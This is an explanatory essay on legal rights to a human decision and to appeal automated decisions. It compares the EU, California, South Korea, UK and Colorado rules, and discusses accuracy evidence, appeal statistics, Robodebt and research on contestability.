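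In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. The ban covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, but an organisation cannot avoid it just by having an employee sign off as a formality.

There are three exceptions, and they leave people with different powers.

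| When a machine may decide alone | Can the person refuse beforehand? | What she can ask for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with her | No | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises it | Only if that law lets her | Whatever safeguards that law provides |
| She has explicitly consented | Yes, by withholding consent | The same as for a contract |

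Strictly speaking, people can opt out only if the organisation needs their consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a lender turns away everyone who withholds it. Someone who needs a contract can't choose beforehand and has to rely on a human reviewing the decision later.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, a serious decision "may be" based solely on automated processing, but only in the same three cases. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition into a conditional permission. Taken literally, the two versions allow the same decisions, since "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" mean the same thing. The wording could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions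 to a prohibition narrowly.

The Commission's other change would have more effect. It would let an organisation use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a court might well rule that an online lender does not need software to decide alone, because the lender could hire staff to read the applications.

The governments of the member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, want to keep the ban. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the ban and its limited exemptions. But the compromise also includes a recital, a passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. According to this recital, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. The online lender would therefore get much of what the Commission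 offered it, but with less legal certainty.

A May draft from the Council of the EU would also exempt some low-risk organisations from giving customers the usual privacy information. The exemption would not apply to organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22, which is sensible because people cannot object to automated decisions they do not know about.

None of this is law yet, and the present Article 22 applies until the EU institutions agree. The governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that a joint draft from two parliamentary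 committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. EDRi warned over the summer that disagreement between political groups could slow the work.

### California's right to refuse

California leaves it to individuals to object to automated decisions. The state's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology on 24 July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the California Office of Administrative Law made them official with its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

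The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, they apply to significant decisions about employment, finance, housing and education. They also apply to significant decisions about health care. Because the rules are part of a consumer privacy law for larger businesses, they do not apply to a state benefits office, whose decisions can do at least as much harm as a lender's.

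A business can stay outside the rules by involving a human. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* says the final definition excludes decisions with "human involvement". The reviewer must review the output, be able to understand it, and have the power to change the decision. People lose the opt-out when a business meets this test, so its reach depends heavily on how strictly the agency applies the test.

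Businesses covered by the rules must notify people before using the technology. The notice must explain what the technology is for, how it works, how to opt out and how the business will make decisions about people who opt out. Websites also need a separate opt-out link, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. If someone opts out before the processing begins, the business may not start it. If they opt out later, the business has up to 15 working days to stop, and it may well have made the decision by then.

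The most important exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. These businesses do not have to offer an opt-out, so the business, rather than the applicant, chooses between an opt-out and an appeal.

There is a decent argument for offering appeals rather than an opt-out at the start. Suppose a lender's software refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants. If 1,000 people opt out at the start, staff must assess all their applications, most of which the software would have approved. If the lender offers appeals instead and 300 of those refused appeal, the same staff can spend more than three times as long on each case and concentrate on people who object to the decision.

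But an appeal comes too late for some decisions. A prospective tenant whom software wrongly rejects on Monday may win her appeal on Friday and find that the flat went to somebody else on Tuesday. Someone applying for a mortgage can probably wait a week. A better exception would require the business to hold the flat, job or place open during the appeal, or let people opt out.

Businesses also do not have to offer an opt-out for some decisions about hiring, admissions, work allocation and pay if they use the technology only for that purpose and have made sure that it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many job applicants will therefore have no right to a human decision-maker, even though employment decisions are covered.

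### South Korea's right comes later

South Korea amended its Personal Information Protection Act in 2023 to let people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties. The right took effect in March 2024. When someone uses it, the organisation must either not apply the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. People can also ask for an explanation.

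South Korea's right to refuse an automated decision resembles an appeal, because the person refuses a decision that the machine has already made. The right does not apply where the organisation relied on consent, a contract or legal authority. Article 22 of the GDPR has nearly the same exceptions, but Europeans who fall under the contract or consent exception keep the right to human intervention, whereas South Koreans keep only the right to an explanation or review. Since few companies process personal data without one of these grounds, the right to refuse may rarely apply.

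### What makes a human alternative real

Someone who opts out of an automated system still needs the loan, the flat or the ride. Legislators can easily forget the details that determine whether she gets it on fair terms.

Applicants need to know that they can choose a human before the software runs, and preferably before they have spent an hour filling in its form. A link at the foot of a website may satisfy a regulator, but applicants who don't know that software will make the decision have no reason to look for it.

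Long waits can defeat the purpose of a human alternative, even when everyone knows it exists. During the pandemic, many American states used the company ID.me to verify the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Those who failed the automated face check could have a video call with an employee, but congressional investigators later found that in some states they had waited for hours. Claimants who had to work a shift or collect a child might not have been able to wait that long.

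The quality of the human alternative is harder to check from outside. The human needs at least the information the machine would have had, and the power to grant anything it could. A bank that sends people who opt out to a junior clerk with a lower lending limit gives them a worse service. The clerk should also reach her own view before she sees any score from the software, or the applicant may still get the machine's decision.

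Asking for a human must not count against anyone. Even a business that avoids obvious penalties can impose a subtle one. If staff notice that people with poor records often ask for a human, they may become suspicious of everyone who asks, including a woman whose work history is just unusual. The business could prevent this by also sending the same staff a random sample of other applications, without telling them who had opted out.

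Price is the most debatable condition. A human-driven taxi costs more to run if the driver's wages exceed the cost of the automation, and it is not obvious that other passengers should subsidise someone who just likes talking to a driver. But a surcharge for having a human decide a disability benefit claim would be deeply unfair, because the claimant needs the benefit and can't get it from another agency.

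Waymo's wheelchair service shows why it matters whether people need the human option. Riders who have to stay in their wheelchair cannot use an ordinary Waymo, so the company sends them a wheelchair-accessible vehicle with a human driver. These riders may not object to the automation, and might even prefer it, but they need a ramp and often someone to secure the chair. A surcharge or a long wait would penalize them for a disability, and closing the human service would leave them without a ride.

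A regulator could assess any human alternative using the measures in American disability rules for transport. These rules let some private transport companies use separate accessible vehicles if they provide an equivalent service, judged by response time, fares, area, hours and limits on capacity, among other things. A company's own records would show if people who opt out of a robotaxi wait 25 minutes on average while everyone else waits five.

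### The argument for a right to a human decision

A right to a human decision needs a justification, since it costs money and slows things down for other people. Most justifications rest on the claim that when an organisation makes a decision that could seriously harm someone, it owes her something only a human decision-maker can supply, and therefore owes her a human decision. Defenders of the right have variously identified this as respect for her dignity, attention to her individual case, accuracy, or the legitimacy of the decision.

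Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examined arguments based on four concerns: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and harm to third parties. He concluded that none of them justified the right. He proposed instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

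The argument from dignity is that a person can understand what losing a home would mean to a claimant and a machine cannot, so letting a machine judge her treats her as an object. This is appealing, but many human decisions are no more respectful. An official who rejects 80 files a day without meeting anyone gives each claimant little thought. Some claimants also find dealing with a human more humiliating, particularly if they have to describe their debts or illness to a stranger. Dignity is therefore a better argument for letting people choose than for banning automated decisions, which would force a human on those who would rather deal with a machine.

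The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of individual judgment in 1954. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs. Similarly, a caseworker may realise that a claimant's gap in employment was due to a hospital stay, while the software has data only on the gap.

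Critics reply that humans generalise too. A loan officer who trusts a steady job is relying on what happened with earlier borrowers, much as a scoring model does. Meehl himself worried that experts see too many "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula, and overrule it when they should leave it alone. The example is also dated, because although a conventional credit model still reads a fixed set of fields, a current language model can read a claimant's letter about her hospital stay and take it into account. So the need for individual attention is a reason to object to software that ignores the letter, but it doesn't by itself require a human to read it.

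The argument from legitimacy is stronger but applies to fewer cases. Part of the reason for having a judge pass a prison sentence is that a public official takes responsibility for it. If software chose the sentence, the court could blame the supplier, and the supplier could blame the data. Huq's supporters can answer that officials remain responsible for the machines they adopt. That may be enough for a parking fine, but a defendant facing ten years in prison can reasonably expect an official to take responsibility for the sentence itself. A private lender doesn't need public authority to refuse a loan, so legitimacy gives its applicants little claim to a human decision.

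Huq's alternative also has weaknesses. In statistics, a score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so 20% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% fail to repay. A model that gave every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a lender. Huq's right is meant to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination as well, so it would have to require much more than calibration. A rejected applicant cannot tell from her rejection alone whether a model works well for people like her, and few people could afford to sue to find out.

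Machines are much easier to test than people. A regulator can run a model on 100,000 old applications in an afternoon and compare its errors for different groups. It cannot do that with a caseworker, who would get tired and might decide the same file differently on another day. If regulators ran these tests and published the results, Huq's right would protect many people who would never get round to opting out.

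### Whether humans are more accurate

Accuracy could justify a general right to choose a human only if humans were better than machines at most serious decisions. The evidence was against this well before modern AI. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) analysed 136 studies comparing experts' judgments with formulas or statistical rules. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

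*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined New York judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. In the researchers' simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but the gains are large enough that some would remain even if those estimates were off by a fair amount.

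In medicine, AI now far outperforms physicians on some tests. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

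The system outperformed humans by 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. Rare diseases suit a machine because doctors have written about them somewhere. But in a simulated case, anyone who asks can get the relevant facts. A real patient may leave out an embarrassing symptom or misunderstand the question, and a physician at the bedside may notice that she is frightened and ask again. The study is therefore strong evidence that a patient should want the machine's opinion, but weaker evidence that she should give up the physician.

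The software organisations use can be far worse than the best systems. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide automatically whether claimants had committed fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and found that 93% involved no fraud. So accuracy supports a right to a human decision only where the software is untested or performs badly, either overall or for a particular group of people.

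### Who should opt out

A machine can be more accurate than humans overall but much less accurate for a few people. In this invented example, 95% of applicants for a benefit are ordinary cases and 5% are unusual, such as people who have worked in several countries. The machine makes mistakes in 1% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones. Human caseworkers make mistakes in 8% of ordinary cases and 15% of unusual ones.

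If the machine decides every case, the error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%. If humans decide every case, it is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 15% = 8.35%. About three-quarters of the machine's errors would fall on the unusual 5%. If only the people with these unusual cases opted out, the error rate would drop to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7%, less than half the machine's rate. An official who compared only the first two rates would choose the machine and abolish the caseworkers needed to achieve this lower rate.

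This result depends on people knowing which group they are in. Let *x* be the share of ordinary applicants who opt out and *y* the share of unusual ones. An ordinary applicant who opts out raises her risk of an error by 7 percentage points, while an unusual one lowers hers by 45. Weighting these by the size of each group gives:

error rate = 3.95% + 6.65% × *x* − 2.25% × *y*

| Ordinary applicants who opt out | Unusual applicants who opt out | Errors per 10,000 applicants |
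|---|---|---|
| None | None | 395 |
| All | All | 835 |
| None | All | 170 |
| 20% | 80% | 348 |
| 40% | 80% | 481 |
| 20% | 20% | 483 |

In the last row, people cannot tell which group they are in, so both groups opt out at the same rate and the opt-out increases errors. For the opt-out to reduce errors, unusual applicants have to be about three times as likely to use it as ordinary ones. In the fifth row, most unusual applicants rightly opt out, but so many ordinary applicants also do so that the opt-out does not reduce errors.

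An applicant who wants to avoid an error should choose a human if she thinks there is more than about a 13.5% chance that she is unusual. If she knows only that 5% of applicants are unusual, she should choose the machine. Every unusual applicant who reasons this way will face a 60% risk of error, even though her reasoning is sound. She needs a notice that helps her judge whether she is unusual, such as "This system often makes mistakes about people who have worked abroad."

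The machine may also be able to flag cases it handles badly. Suppose it refers 90% of unusual cases to a human, along with 5% of ordinary ones by mistake. This would result in about 226 errors per 10,000 applicants, far fewer than with the opt-out in the fourth row. Caseworkers would decide only 925 cases instead of 2,300, so they could take more time over each. An agency could do this and still let people opt out, which would help some of the people whose unusual cases the machine missed.

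Error counts leave out what applicants want. Some will choose a human because they want someone to listen, even if they know that the human is more likely to be wrong. That is reasonable when only they bear the consequences, but harder to defend when thousands of such choices lengthen the queue for applicants who need a human to get the right answer.

### People who cannot opt out

Pedestrians do not choose whether the cars they encounter are driverless. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had not booked a ride or agreed to take part in a test.

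It is hard to see how the law could let a pedestrian opt out of driverless cars. She could avoid them only by staying away from the streets where they run, which may include her own. If any resident could refuse them for the whole street, one objector could decide for everyone else. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found a crude substitute for an opt-out: placing a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet made it stop and stay there. This let pedestrians stop the cars, but it also left them blocking the road, possibly with people inside.

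Pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing the street with driverless cars, just as they cannot opt out of sharing it with human drivers, including drunk ones. If driverless cars hit fewer people, pedestrians may be better off among them, whatever they think of the technology. But because pedestrians cannot choose for themselves, the decision to allow the cars has to be a public one, and the people who make it should know how the cars behave towards people outside them as well as towards paying passengers.

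Huq's proposal suits pedestrians better than loan applicants, because a well-tested machine is the most anyone can offer a pedestrian. The tests would have to measure more than average performance, as in the benefits example. A car may be excellent at avoiding adults who cross at junctions but poor at recognising someone who is crawling after a fall or moving backwards in a wheelchair. These people cannot ask for a human driver as the car approaches, so the company has to find out beforehand how its software responds to them.

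## Appealing after the decision

When an automated decision denies someone a loan, a benefit or medical care, she may not learn that software was involved until she gets the refusal letter. By then it is too late to opt out or override the decision, so she can only appeal. In California, a business can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out.

An appeal usually needs eight parts. The organisation has to give the person notice of the decision and reasons for it. The person needs a chance to add facts, and both sides need a deadline. A reviewer must have the power to change the result, and the organisation should suspend the decision until the reviewer rules. A person who wins needs a remedy, such as back payment, and the organisation should correct its system so that the same error does not harm other people.

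### One refused claim

In this invented case, a health insurer's software denies coverage for three more weeks in a nursing facility for a man with a broken hip. His record wrongly lists him as able to climb stairs alone, because a clerk filed another patient's physiotherapy note under his name. If the appeals process works properly, the insurer tells him about the denial the next day and cites the note, and his daughter sends in the correct assessment. A reviewer overturns the denial within three days, and the man keeps his bed in the meantime. The insurer pays, then searches its files for other misplaced notes.

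Without notice, the family would first learn of the refusal from the facility's bill. If the letter gave only "not medically necessary" as the reason, his daughter would not know about the note, so she would probably write about his pain and not mention the stairs. If she knew about the note but could not send in the correct assessment, the reviewer would have the same file the software used and would reasonably uphold the refusal.

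A deadline that binds only the patient may be worse than no deadline. If he has ten days to appeal and the letter goes to his home while he is in the facility, he can lose his right to appeal before he sees the letter. If the insurer has no deadline, a reviewer can take five weeks to approve a three-week stay. Even if the reviewer agrees with the family, the appeal won't help the patient unless the reviewer can change the decision.

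Suppose everything else works, but the insurer stops paying at once. The man goes home on Friday, falls on the stairs on Sunday, and wins his appeal on Monday. If the insurer then treats the matter as closed because he has already left, the appeal does nothing for him. If nobody removes the other patient's note from his record, the software will use it again for his next claim, and it will still be missing from her record.

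Organisations have most reason to resist suspending a decision during an appeal, because if the appeal fails they may never recover what they paid out in the meantime. American courts have long treated suspension as a question of what the person stands to lose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must hold a hearing before they cut off welfare payments, because the recipient may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost.

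Suspending a decision during an appeal suits decisions that take away something a person already has. A lender can't sensibly suspend the refusal of a new loan, since that would mean lending the money. People appealing the refusal of a new application need a quick answer instead.

### What five laws provide

The table compares the laws on each part. An entry of "no" means that the provision does not require it, although another law might.

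| Part | GDPR, Article 22(3) | UK Act of 2025 | Colorado SB 26-189 | EU AI Act, Article 86 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In other articles | Yes | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | No | Yes |
| Reasons | In other articles | "Information about" the decision | The decision and the software's role in it | Yes, on request | Yes |
| Adding facts | Yes | Yes | Correction of wrong data | No | Yes, in the complaint |
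| Deadline | One month to respond, under Article 12 | Ministers may set one | None for the review | None | At least six months to complain; outside bodies normally have 90 days |
| Reviewer with power | Human intervention | Human intervention | Yes, if "commercially reasonable" | No | Yes, at the platform; outside bodies cannot bind it |
| Suspension | No | No | No | No | No |
| Remedy | Not specified | Not specified | Reconsideration | No | Reversal, if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
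| Correction for others | No | No | No | No | No |

These laws don't require an organisation to delay the effect of its decision, or to look for other people with the same problem after it loses an appeal, though the man with the broken hip would need it to do both.

The United Kingdom has made appeals more important by loosening its restrictions on fully automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, lets organisations fully automate most decisions that seriously affect people. They must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards",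 and notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

The legal charity Public Law Project objected to the change in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, warning of a missed opportunity to improve and clarify the safeguards. The criticism seems fair, as the Act sets no deadline for a reviewer's answer and doesn't specify what the reviewer must check, though ministers can add both by regulation. The public may also struggle to find out what has changed. *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, still describes the old ban. It gives organisations one month, or up to three in some cases, to answer a request not to be subject to an automated decision, usually without charging a fee.

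The Colorado General Assembly's more detailed *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 act on AI and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers software that only influences a decision, whereas the British safeguards don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved. After an adverse decision, people can correct wrong facts about themselves, but not "opinions, predictions, scores". They can also have a human review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". A business with thin margins could try to use those words to refuse all reviews.

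The man with the broken hip would get little help from Colorado's law even if he lived there. Most of it does not apply to organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except when they act as employers. Individuals cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, normally after giving the business 60 days to fix the problem. Legislators budgeted for the equivalent of two-fifths of an additional employee in the first year.

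Colorado's attorney general also has to write detailed rules by the start date. The office filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled comments to close on 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Under the draft, an employer that cannot give the principal reasons for an adverse result would break the law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Another law firm, Ogletree (2026), says the draft also reinforces the reviewer's independence and authority. If the final rules keep these provisions, employers will have to stop using products whose makers cannot explain individual results.

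Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation but not to an appeal. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the decision's main elements, even if a human made the final decision.

Article 86 formally started to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law the EU adopted that summer, postponed many of the Act's other duties, but the adopted text from the Council of the EU defers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. Still, the right may have little practical effect for now. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A lender could argue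 that no system is legally high-risk until then.

After that date, lenders may have a second argument, based on the amended Article 111. It applies the Act to operators of older high-risk systems only if the systems' design changes significantly after the postponed rules start. Read literally, this could exempt a lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept an old scoring model unchanged. Courts may well read the provision more narrowly, because a literal reading would reward organisations for keeping their oldest software. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

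The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has the most complete appeal process of the five. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give specific reasons and disclose any use of automation. The user can complain free of charge, and the platform may not rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but the platform does not have to follow its decision. Most post removals are not high-risk, but a small trader can lose her income if her account is suspended.

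### How many people appeal

The best numbers on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans in place of the government's own scheme. These insurers often require doctors to get their approval before treatment, which is called prior authorization. They refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

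That works out at roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while more than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. Appeals have become somewhat more common since 2019, when people appealed 7.5% of refusals, according to KFF. The success rate has stayed high throughout, and was 83.2% in 2022.

For 2025, KFF used figures that insurers now have to publish themselves. *Where prior authorization stands* (Becker's, 2026) reports that 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the insurance marketplaces for individual buyers. Insurers had refused 12%, 14% and 18% of standard requests in these three markets respectively. The data come from 14 insurers with about 71 million members (MedCity News, *Insurers Denied 12%-18% of Prior Authorization Requests in 2025*, 2026). The fall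 from 80.7% to 67% may therefore reflect a change in the data rather than better decisions.

These figures include refusals by clinicians as well as by software, so they show how people use appeals but not how accurate the software is.

Online platforms handle far more appeals. In early 2026 the European Commission reported that users had challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that the platforms had reversed almost 50 million, or 30%. Few users take their disputes to outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms probably receive more weak complaints than insurers do, because complaining takes only a few taps, while a patient appealing to an insurer may need a doctor's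 letter. That alone could explain much of the gap between the platforms' 30% reversal rate and the insurers' 80.7%.

### What a reversal rate does not measure

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 80. The 80% reversal rate applies only to the appealed refusals, because nobody has reviewed the other 900. If the reviewers judged all 100 appeals correctly, the number of wrong refusals could range from 80 (8%), if the other 900 were all right, to 980 (98%), if they were all wrong.

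Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *q* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. Then:

error rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*

Appeal records give *a* and *r* but not *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The table shows the resulting range for Medicare Advantage in 2024 and for three invented insurers.

| Insurer | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
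|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Few appeals | 2% | 95% | 1.9% | 99.9% |
| Many appeals | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

The insurer with the lowest share of successful appeals in the table has the most proven errors, because so many more of its patients appealed. A regulator who ranked insurers by reversal rate alone would rank it best, even though it might be the worst. An insurer could also lower its reversal rate simply by making appeals easier, because that would bring in weaker cases.

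A small random sample narrows the range a great deal. If the insurer in the first row checked 100 of its 900 unappealed refusals and found 10 wrong, *q* would be about 10% and the overall error rate about 17%. Allowing for sampling error, the true overall rate would probably lie between 13% and 24%.

Even the lower limit assumes that every reversed decision was wrong. If a doctor sends a missing scan with the appeal, the first refusal may have been right given the papers the insurer had. The patient should still get the treatment, but preventing similar refusals may require a better form rather than better software.

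### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If they had reported less, it calculated a debt.

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The averaging would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

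Under Robodebt, a person who owed nothing had to clear herself by producing payslips or bank statements that could be several years old, perhaps from a time when she worked for an employer that no longer existed. The agency could have asked employers for their payroll records, as its staff used to, but it left this work to her. She had notice, a chance to add facts and a right of appeal, but these gave her little protection because the agency treated its own calculation as true until she disproved it.

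Some people did appeal and win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings or apply them to anyone else, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

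A handful of appeals could have ended the scheme in 2017 if the government had applied Carney's rulings to everyone in the same position. The fault was in the formula, not in individual files, so correcting it one file at a time would have taken hundreds of thousands of appeals.

### What someone needs to know to contest a decision

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that Americans should have an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. They were responding to proposals that relied on testing systems in advance and supervising them as a whole, and wanted the right in addition to those measures.

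Kaminski and Urban classify such rights by whether they set precise rules or a general standard, and by whether they offer only a procedure or also settle what the person is entitled to. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is a general standard for a procedure, since it guarantees a chance to contest but leaves the organisation to work out how. American law on credit-card bills sets precise rules and also settles what the customer is entitled to. She has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, the card company must resolve the matter within two billing cycles, and she can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. None of the five laws in the earlier table provides this kind of suspension during a dispute.

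Precise rules suit disputes that are common and depend on a few facts. They are easier to enforce, and a customer can follow them without a lawyer. It is harder to write precise rules for deciding whether a patient still needs nursing care, although a legislator could still specify the deadlines and the patient's right to stay where they are.

An appeals procedure is of little use to people who don't know what to put in their appeal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that an organisation revoke its decision. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Advice to do one more internship is recourse, but it doesn't help an applicant if the software overlooked an internship she had already done.

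Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a decision from justifying the use of the model. Developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable, while the person affected has to find the error in her own case. Robodebt's victims had to do both, because the government had never shown that income averaging worked.

Many organisations explain a refusal with a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Huang and Grote find these explanations poor at exposing errors in the data, because the applicant learns what would have changed the result but not whether the lender has her current income right. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions.

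Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead an organisation, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. In their account, a lender estimates the probability *p*(*x*) that an applicant with recorded features *x* will repay, and approves the loan if *p*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*. The estimate can be wrong, or *x* can contain false information or leave out something that matters.

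Explanations mostly show that the model makes a mistake on a case similar to the applicant's. For instance, a loan applicant may learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her intuition is right, its conflict with the model does not show that the decision about her was wrong. Almost every model makes mistakes on some cases. Her intuition may also be mistaken, since two nearly identical applicants should get different decisions if one is 17 and the other 18.

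The table applies their distinctions to an appeal. The last column goes a little beyond their argument, since they are concerned mainly with reversal.

| What the applicant can show | What follows | What it should be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| A very similar applicant would have succeeded | There may be a wrong decision nearby | Starting a review |
| Asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances | The model's estimates are off somewhere nearby | Starting a review |
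| Equally good models disagree about her | The result depended partly on arbitrary choices | A fresh decision by a person |
| The lender had a fact wrong, and correcting it changes the result | The decision fails by the lender's own model | Overturning |
| A relevant fact that the model never considered, strong enough to settle the matter | The decision is wrong in her case | Overturning |

Disagreement between models is the least familiar kind of evidence. A lender could train many models on the same data, all equally accurate overall and differing only in details such as the random numbers used to start training. If 12 of 20 such models refuse an applicant and 8 approve her, one group must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the share that refuse and the share that approve.

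Freiesleben and colleagues think this is sometimes enough to justify a reversal. But the limit can never exceed 50%, so by itself it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The split between the models is more informative. If 18 of the 20 would approve her and the lender uses one of the other two, the refusal is hard to defend, even though the limit is only 10%.

Appealing on the ground that the facts were wrong is more straightforward. If the lender's own model would approve the applicant if it used her true income, the lender can refuse her only by doubting the model it relies on. To appeal this way, she has to see the data and be able to test what the model decides with the corrected data. The man with the broken hip could overturn his refusal this way once his daughter saw the physiotherapy note. An appeal can also succeed on new facts, as when a student flagged for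 cheating by software produces her dated drafts.

A plausible complaint should be enough to start a review. An organisation should not demand the evidence in the last two rows first, because it usually holds the data and the model, and a person may need the review to get that evidence. Tax offices work in roughly this way when a taxpayer reports that a figure looks wrong.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025. Of the 120 that had ended, people with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11, those with partial access won 56 of 58, and those with full access won 45 of 51. All six losses in the full-access group were claims against platforms, which American law shields from liability for what their users post.

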